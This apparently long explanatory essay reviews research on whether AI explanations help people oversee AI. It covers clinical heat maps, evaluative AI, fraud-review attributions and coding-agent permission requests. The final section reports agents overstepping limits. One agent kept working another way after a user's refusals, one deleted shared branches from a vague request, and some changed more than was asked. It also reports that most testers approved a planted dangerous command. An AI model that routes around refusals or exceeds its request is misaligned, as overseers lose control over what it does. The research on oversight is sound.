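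More experience with heat maps might not solve this, because a strange map can mean that either the model or the map is wrong. The medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar told ScienceBlog that such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". A clinician who has often seen misplaced heat maps on correct diagnoses could reasonably ignore another misplaced map.

The clinician would not have had to work out the bias if they had been told, "this model gives every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score." But someone would have to discover the bias before writing that warning, and it would then be better to repair or withdraw the model.

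The heat map also did little to help clinicians decide what to do. A clinician who worked out that the model was responding to age would know to ignore its score, but still wouldn't know whether the patient had pneumonia. They would have to rely on their own judgment, which was right 73 per cent of the time. A bright region inside the lungs would not identify the condition either, because pneumonia and fluid from heart failure both appear there. When the model gave a condition a low score, the clinician received no map, so they had no help in checking whether the model had missed something.

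Heat maps have added little even when the AI's advice was good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

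### Reasons that persuade and reasons that can be checked

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites this among several studies in which explanations improve decisions when the AI is correct and worsen them when it is not. A recommendation seems better supported when it comes with a reason, and most people will not examine the reason closely enough to tell whether it is sound.

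Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose a program warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin and links to the note that records the reaction. The doctor can open the note and see whether it supports the warning. Studying a heat map, however, doesn't show the doctor whether the diagnosis is right.

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide that it is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as partly a result of weighing costs against benefits, and found less of it when explanations made checking cheaper. A simple version of this argument is that checking is worthwhile if

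p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose that advice is wrong one time in five, a check reveals half the errors, and each missed error adds 20 minutes of later work. Checking then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 minutes of later work, so an explanation is worth checking if that takes one minute but not if it takes three. Jabbour's heat maps were quick to look at, but they probably revealed almost none of the model's errors to most clinicians. Clinicians who did not know that a model could be systematically biased would also have underestimated how often it was wrong. In medicine, the patient bears most of the harm from an error while the clinician spends the time checking, so a busy clinician may check less often than the patient would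 want.

Citations are one way to make answers easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and tested it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

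The table covers the cases in which either CORA or the physician's first answer was right, but not both.

| | Physician judged that a source supported CORA | Physician judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

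Citations were a useful signal overall. CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 66 per cent when they did not. But in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physician abandoned a correct one. They had checked whether the source agreed with the answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer is right for the patient. For example, a guideline can support a treatment for rosacea when the patient has a different rash.

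These figures do not prove that the citations caused the switches. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting sources at random, and physicians who were already unsure of their own answer may have been quicker to see support for CORA's answer. The groups in the bottom row are also small. A fairer test of citations would show some physicians the same answers without sources.

### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

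Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the problem starts with the recommendation, because people tend to fixate on it once they have seen it. An explanation that defends the recommendation makes this worse. Even a contrastive explanation, like the one for the ship's manoeuvre, gives only reasons for the system's choice and against the alternative.

Miller proposes that a system should instead provide evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider, an approach he calls evaluative AI. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing among them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back count in favour of it, while the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change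 of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

This follows how good diagnosticians work, according to research that Miller cites. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

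Le and colleagues calculate the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the finding is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. The table applies this to a patient with respiratory failure, using invented frequencies and natural logarithms.

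| Finding | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Weight for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 60% | 20% | +1.10 |
| Swollen legs | 10% | 40% | −1.39 |
| Age 80 or over | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.29 |

If the probability of pneumonia was 50 per cent before the clinician considered these findings, it is now about 43 per cent. Adding the rows is strictly valid only if the findings are independent of each other once the diagnosis is known, which is seldom quite true. The separate rows matter more to the clinician than the total, because they show that heart failure alone would not explain the fever.

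A table like this would make the pneumonia bias in Jabbour's study much easier to spot. If the model used age as a shortcut, the table would show a large positive weight beside "age 80 or over", and the clinician could question it without interpreting a bright patch of bone. This works only if the model's inputs have names. An X-ray model takes pixels as inputs, so somebody must first translate them into concepts a doctor would recognise. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of skin cancer.

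Experiments on Miller's proposal have produced conflicting results. Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to estimate whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. The table gives each group's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and what turned out to be true, so lower scores are better.

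| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence for it | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

People made slightly better estimates when they saw evidence about every option, and they took no longer. Hiding only the prediction also reduced agreement with wrong predictions, but people missed far more of the right ones. Perhaps they could not tell which price the evidence was about.

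The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Showing people evidence about every option, instead of a recommendation, cut their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with right ones by about 7. If these rates held for a better model, the recommendation would lead to more right answers once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then answered correctly. The rates would probably change as people got used to a better model. Still, an experiment in which half the advice is wrong favours any display that makes people agree less.

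Evidence can mislead people just as a recommendation can. In a second experiment, where 95 people explained their choices, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the right answer was high. A biased diagnostic model would also produce biased evidence, and its users would have to notice which item was suspicious.

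*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Those who could open the evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people with no help and 0.17 for those who saw only the model's estimate, but the differences were not statistically significant. People with access to the evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per stranger than people with no help.

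Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click to see the evidence opened both sides every time. Miller had acknowledged that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Kornowicz's participants may also have had little to gain, because the model was not much better than they were. Miller intended the approach for experts with important decisions and time to explore them. Both experiments used members of the public on tasks they would seldom face, so neither shows how the approach would work for a doctor with a breathless patient.

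A less drastic change is to withhold only the doubtful recommendations. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians treating the same three causes of respiratory failure. When the system withheld potentially harmful predictions, clinicians were less affected by its errors overall, but they more often failed to treat a condition the patient had. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment assumed that the system could identify its harmful predictions, but a model with a hidden bias may be most confident in those predictions.

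### Written reasons from language models

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might explain a model better than images. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of written output from GPT-4, an older language model. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to receive no AI advice, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans.

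Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. This is a larger benefit than has been found for heat maps. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their results on wrong advice give that conclusion little support:

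| Output | Wrong diagnoses, of 20 | How often radiologists followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 5 | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 7 (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the improvement may instead have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. Among cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. It was still associated with improvement in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so it may have had some benefit of its own.

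The result for the ranked list is more surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. But this list ranked the diagnoses by likelihood and gave a reason for each, so it still amounted to a recommendation. Miller's approach would leave out the ranking and add the evidence against each diagnosis. The high rates are also based on only seven wrong diagnoses, which may have been harder cases.

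Fluent explanations carry the same risk as other explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

A stronger model leaves fewer errors for a clinician to catch, but makes it harder for the clinician to add anything. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75 per cent on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82 per cent when they formed their own opinion first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the clinicians who used it.

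## Reviewing card payments for fraud

An online shop reviewing card payments loses far more by approving a 2,000-dollar fraud than by turning away a customer with a 20-dollar order, so it can't count all errors equally, as diagnosis experiments usually do. Its analyst also has only a minute or so to review each payment. An explanation could make the analyst more accurate and still lose the shop money, by preventing the cheap errors or by taking too long to read.

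Few researchers have tested how explanations affect fraud analysts' decisions. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) cites Zafar and Wu's finding that more than 80 per cent of studies of explainable fraud detection measured how well the model predicted fraud instead of how good its explanations were. Two linked experiments did measure the effect on decisions, using the same three professional analysts and real payments, and reached different conclusions.

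### Approve, decline or escalate

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how the merchant in both experiments handles payments. A model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments below 500 (82 per cent of them) and declines those above 617 (3 per cent). Analysts mostly see the payments in between, where the model is least certain.

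For each payment, the analyst can look through 112 fields, including the goods, the billing and shipping addresses, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the history of the card. The analyst then approves the payment, declines it, or escalates it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. Escalation usually leads to the right decision but takes about ten minutes.

The explanations in both experiments were feature attributions. They listed the six fields that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away. Three popular methods produced them. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a payment and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. SHAP averages what a field adds to the score over different combinations of the other fields. TreeInterpreter works only on models built from decision trees and adds up how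 the prediction changes at each branch.

### An apparent benefit

In the earlier experiment, described in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 200 payments with the data alone, 200 with the score added, and 300 with each kind of explanation. The analysts could only approve or decline each payment. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

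| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

Analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Seeing its score made them faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than chance. Explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy. However, the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, though Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were.

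The mix of payments was also unfamiliar to the analysts. Half were fraudulent, compared with about 15 per cent of the payments they normally review. Someone who expects the lower rate will approve far too many payments, and the analysts did so, catching only 36 per cent of the frauds when they had the data alone.

### What the 2022 experiment changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the three analysts, the merchant's only fraud reviewers, and gave them payments they had not seen before.

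| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Extra comparisons | None | Explanations made of random or irrelevant fields |
| Payments for each display | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers set its weights from the merchant's data and the analysts' advice. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, which covers the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraudsters. Declining a genuine payment costs 0.8 times its value, because the merchant has a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing future purchases worth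 three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a genuine payment earns four times its value, including those future purchases.

With these weights, an analyst should decline a payment when the probability of fraud is above 0.8/3.8, or 21 per cent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it ignores the weights. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the real analysts were with any display. But if frauds and genuine payments are of similar size, that analyst would lose (0.15 × 3)/(0.85 × 4), or about 13 per cent, of the possible revenue, which is more than the real analysts lost.

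| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 seconds | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 seconds | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 seconds | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 seconds | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 seconds | 2.6% |
| With random fields | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 seconds | 1.2% |
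| With irrelevant fields | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 seconds | 1.6% |

TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. The irrelevant fields included the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

The score saved 28 seconds per payment. Most of that probably came from fewer escalations. The researchers added ten minutes for each one, so the drop from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent accounts for about 22 seconds per payment. None of the explanations significantly reduced losses compared with the score alone, and taken together they made analysts significantly slower. Random fields did about as well as real explanations. LIME would have ranked first on accuracy alone, but it also had the largest loss in the table, although that difference in loss could be due to chance.

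The analysts said they were sure of their decision on 24 per cent of payments with the score alone and on 36 per cent with LIME, but they did not escalate significantly less often. They could tell sensible explanations from silly ones, since they rated the random and irrelevant ones much lower, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

This is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a small one, because with 500 payments per display, a real difference of about a percentage point in revenue could easily go unnoticed. A merchant would care about a difference of that size. All three analysts saw the displays in the same order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant ones last, so practice may explain why random fields took less time than TreeSHAP. The analysts also received no feedback, which might have taught them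 to use the explanations better. Several things changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change made the apparent benefit disappear.

In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense to them, while another double-checked each one. The analysts wanted reasons they could check against other data or their team's past decisions, and a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. One asked for all the important fields in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

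### What an explanation is worth

A null result like this leaves open whether the analysts used good information badly or the explanations had nothing to offer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities with decision theory. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. For information V, that reasoner's expected payoff is

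R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Here, s is the true state (fraud or genuine), a is the action, and u(a, s) is the payoff. The reasoner works out the probability of fraud from what V shows, chooses the best action for that probability, and averages the payoff over everything V might have shown. The value of an explanation is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it.

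For most explanations that value is exactly zero. If X is the payment's data, Ŷ the score and Z an explanation computed from them, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation is a function of things the ideal reasoner already has, so it can't add any information about fraud. For example, "The address is new" is one of the 112 fields the reasoner has already taken into account. By the same argument, the score adds nothing for a reasoner who has all the model's inputs. A phone call to the customer could add information, because it brings in a fact from outside those inputs.

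This limits how explanations can help, but they can still be useful because people are not ideal reasoners. An analyst cannot weigh 112 fields in a minute, so a short list of fields may save effort or include one they would have missed. An explanation can also help an analyst combine the model's output with something only the analyst knows.

### A 200-dollar payment

Suppose a customer pays 200 dollars for goods on which the shop makes 20 dollars. If the payment is fraudulent and the analyst approves it, the shop loses 200 dollars in goods and fees. If it is genuine and the analyst declines it, the shop loses its 20-dollar margin. The analyst should decline when

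200p > 20(1 − p)

where p is the probability of fraud. That happens when p is above 20/220, or about 9 per cent.

The model estimates a 12 per cent probability of fraud, so the analyst should decline the payment. The main reason given in the explanation is a new delivery address. The analyst knows that this customer has just moved house, which is information the model lacks, and lowers the estimate to 5 per cent.

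| Probability of fraud | Expected loss from approving | Expected loss from declining | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, from the score | 24.00 dollars | 17.60 dollars | Decline |
| 5%, after the explanation | 10.00 dollars | 19.00 dollars | Approve |

The expected loss falls by 7.60 dollars, from 17.60 to 10. Changing the decision saves slightly more, 9 dollars, because declining would have cost 19 dollars at the new estimate.

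To value the explanation, the shop has to include the cases where it changes nothing. Suppose the analyst knows that the customer has moved in half of these cases. In the other half, the probability of fraud must be 19 per cent for the average to stay at 12, and the analyst declines the payment as before, with an expected loss of 16.20 dollars. The average loss is 13.10 dollars with the explanation and 17.60 without it, so the explanation is worth 4.50 dollars per payment of this kind. If only one payment in a hundred is of this kind, that comes to 4.5 cents per payment reviewed. Ten seconds of reading by an analyst who earns 30 dollars an hour costs about 8 cents, so the shop would do better to show the explanation only when an address has changed.

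All of this assumes that the analyst would have overlooked the address without help. An analyst who would have noticed it anyway gains nothing.

The analyst could also mistakenly count the move twice, if the customer had updated their account and the model had already used that record. The true probability would still be 12 per cent, and approving would cost 24 dollars instead of 17.60. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction between how much a signal could help if someone used it optimally and how much it does help people who misread it or give it the wrong weight. A more accurate fraud model will not necessarily help an analyst more, because the benefit depends on how useful its signal is together with what the analyst already knows.

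Fok and Weld require that an explanation let people verify the answer, and "the address is new" does not let anyone verify that a payment is fraudulent. Guo and colleagues reject this requirement because information that reveals little about the truth can still prompt people to make better use of their private knowledge. Fok and Weld could fairly reply that the analyst did verify whether the reason for suspicion applied to this customer.

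### Looking for what people miss

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend some checks before running an experiment to measure what people do with an explanation. A researcher first calculates how much better an ideal reasoner would do with the data than with no information about the individual case. If there is little to gain, no explanation can help much. The researcher then collects people's unaided decisions and calculates how much useful information those decisions don't reflect.

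They applied this to two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words also raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with which words the model used. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by at most 2 points in either direction.

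The merchant's analysts seem more like the people judging product reviews. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model and the analysts pick up the same signals, which would explain why the score made the analysts faster without reducing losses.

It may be possible to build explanations around what people miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted SHAP to highlight the inputs through which a prediction adds most to people's own judgments. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. They disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", which one of the models could interpret but people could not.

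People's average error fell by 6.0 percentage points when they saw that model's prediction without an explanation, by 5.9 points with ordinary SHAP, and by 6.9 points with the added highlights. With a model that used only the four facts people could understand, the highlights reduced the error by 5.3 points, which was below the average for that model's three displays. The highlights therefore helped when the model used information people lacked, but may have done harm with the simpler model. The researchers created that gap in people's knowledge on purpose, so a fraud team would first have to find out whether it has a similar gap.

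### Testing explanations on a machine

Professional analysts are scarce, and testing each new explanation method takes hundreds of their decisions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed screening methods with a model before testing them on people. The researcher assembles examples of exactly what a user would see, labels each with the right answer to the user's task, trains a model on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the model does much better with one explanation than with another, that explanation contains more usable information for the task.

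Chen and colleagues compared such models with people on several tasks. In one, people saw the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether the price would rise if the length increased. In another, they had to say whether someone had filled gaps in a model's training data with average values. Each group had 20 people.

| Task and explanation | Simulated user | People |
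|---|---|---|
| Furniture: LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Furniture: SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Furniture: no explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data: LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Faulty data: SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Faulty data: no explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulation picked the better method both times, though that method differed between the tasks. LIME suits the furniture question because it estimates how the output changes near a particular case. A SHAP score describes how much the table's current length contributed to the price, and a positive score does not mean that a longer table would cost more. Ranking explanation methods without naming a task therefore makes little sense. The simulated scores were far above the human ones, so they are a poor guide to how well people will do.

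Martin, Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the merchant's payments in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023). They trained each simulated analyst on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500. The simulated analysts lost 9.7 per cent of possible revenue without an explanation and between 7.1 and 10.3 per cent with one, depending on the explanation method. The differences were within the margin of error, as they had been for the real analysts. If the merchant had run this test first, it might have looked for better explanations before using its analysts' time.

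The agreement holds only for the overall result. On individual payments, the simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' choices no better than the fraud score did.

A simulation can indicate that an explanation adds no usable information to the rest of the display, at least for the kind of model the researcher trained. A person might still benefit, because they may have information the simulated analyst lacks, such as that the customer has moved. A good result also does not show that people will understand the explanation or have time to read it. An explanation computed from the payment and the score contains no new information, so a perfect simulated analyst would never perform better with it. When an imperfect one does, the explanation has made existing information easier to learn from. That may be useful to people too, but they may find different things hard.

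Martin and colleagues also simulated a display that left out the payment itself and showed only the score and the six fields chosen by TreeInterpreter. The loss hardly changed, rising from 7.1 to 7.2 per cent, so an analyst might be able to read six fields instead of 112. But the analysts said that all the fields matter about equally when a payment is genuine, and nobody has tested the shorter display with analysts.

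Researchers have also begun to use language models as stand-ins for people. *ConSim* (2025) does this on a large scale to compare explanations, but describes it as an approximation that does not replace human studies. More recent evidence shows that the approximation can be far off. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues asked people to judge whether short posts were by a person or an AI, using written hints. People were right 51 per cent of the time. A language model told to act as a person and given the same kind of hints was right 76 per cent of the time, probably because it could already recognise AI text.

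### Training explanations on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues then used real decisions to improve the hints. They collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small model to predict, for any post and hint, how likely a person was to answer correctly. That prediction became the reward for training a language model to write hints such as "Look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts". In a randomised experiment with 1,277 people, the results were:

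| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 50.2% |
| Hints from the untrained model | 51.2% |
| Hints trained on a language model's simulated decisions | 55.2% |
| Hints trained on real people's decisions | 63.8% |

Hints trained on which explanations people preferred did no better than the simulated ones. The same method raised accuracy from about 51 to 62 per cent when people guessed a US politician's party from a speech.

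This is a much larger effect than any explanation had on the fraud analysts, but the volunteers had more to gain, because they started at chance and the language model was good at the task. The hints may also have worked partly as disguised recommendations. After training, 81 per cent of the hints for AI-written posts pointed to features that suggest AI, compared with less than 40 per cent for the other methods. No group saw only the model's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the hints helped more than the verdict alone would have. The hints could also mislead people when the model is wrong.

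When people can see the model's answer, recent studies still find little benefit from adding reasons. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, found no significant improvement in decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles and saw an AI's answer before its explanation. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 34 per cent when the answer was wrong and fell from 65 to 62 per cent when it was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

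A shop could instead combine independent judgments from its analysts and the AI. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), this method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while combining independent judgments added 3 percentage points. Combining did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely above chance and had little to contribute. Fraud analysts could make their own decision before seeing the score and escalate only when the two disagree, but the shop would lose much of the time that the score saves.

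## Approving the actions of software agents

A fraud analyst makes one decision about each payment, but someone who gives a job to a software agent may have to make hundreds of decisions about it. The agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, reading files, running commands and using other programs, and sometimes stops to ask the user for permission.

These jobs have become long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, reported that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on difficult tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert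 needs (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent itself may finish much sooner. It will also fail on about half of the tasks that long, and the user has to find out which ones.

Reading every step is impractical. If a job produced 300 requests for permission and the user spent 20 seconds on each, answering them would take 100 minutes, scattered through the day. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

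### Actions, plans and results

A user can check an agent's work before a single action, before the whole job, or at the end.

| What the user reviews | What the user decides | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Allow it, refuse it or limit it | What it will affect, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the job needs it |
| A plan | Approve it, correct it or narrow it | How the agent has interpreted the request, what it has assumed, and what it will leave alone |
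| The finished result | Accept it, send it back or undo it | Whether it does what the user asked, what else changed, and what nobody has tested |

An agent that misunderstands the request can take 300 harmless actions and still build the wrong program, so a user who checks only the actions will miss the error. If the user looks only at the finished code, they may never learn that the agent deleted a folder along the way.

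Developers report intervening mostly because of misunderstandings. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they had requested. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command, although permission requests are mainly meant for such commands.

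### A request to delete files

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to repair a build, the process that turns source code into a working program. Two hours later the build stops because the disk is full, and the agent asks to delete two folders. The request could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Raw command | `rm -rf data/cache data/runs` |
| Plain words | Delete the folders "cache" and "runs" and everything in them. |
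| Consequences | This permanently deletes 38 GB. The cache (22 GB) can be downloaded again in 20 minutes. The runs folder (16 GB) holds test results from March and has no backup. The build needs 15 GB. You asked for the build to be repaired; the agent chose these folders. |

The plain-words version helps someone who cannot read the command to perceive it correctly. Most developers can already read the command, so they gain almost nothing from this version. Neither of the first two versions includes a warning about the March results. The third version shows the developer that deleting the cache alone would free enough space, so the developer can allow that and refuse the rest.

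The last line of the message matters because a request is often vaguer than the action it leads to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A message such as "you asked for a clean-up; the agent has taken this to include the shared copies" would have shown the doubtful step to the one person who knew what the request meant.

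Developers seem to want these facts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69 per cent were less likely to allow deletion than other actions, 23 per cent would never allow it, and 67 per cent were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. One interviewee asks the agent why a file should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. The researchers recommend that a permission request show whether the user can reverse the action, and how.

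Software cannot always work out the consequences in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and file systems, counts uninformative approval requests as a factor in 31 of them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. To state the effect, the software would have to analyse the script or try it on a copy of the files. If the analysis missed something, a list of consequences that looked complete might do more harm than the command alone, because the user would have less reason to look further.

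Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. An agent may be allowed to copy customer records into a working folder and allowed to publish that folder, but doing both leaks the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a request screen that links a new action to the relevant earlier actions and rules. In its user study, 20 volunteers decide using this screen and another 20 using the same facts in chronological order, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the facts are organised. This is a better test than comparing a full message with a bare command, because the full message could do better just by containing more information.

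One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the earlier refusals. A plain "allow" or "deny" button does not record what a person objects to. In the build example, a developer who refuses the deletion should be able to say whether they object to this command or to losing the March results by any means.

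### How often people approve, and what they read

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests; the company had earlier reported 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if 98 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 of them.

Anthropic also reports an experiment that tests for carelessness more directly. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command was set up not to run, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

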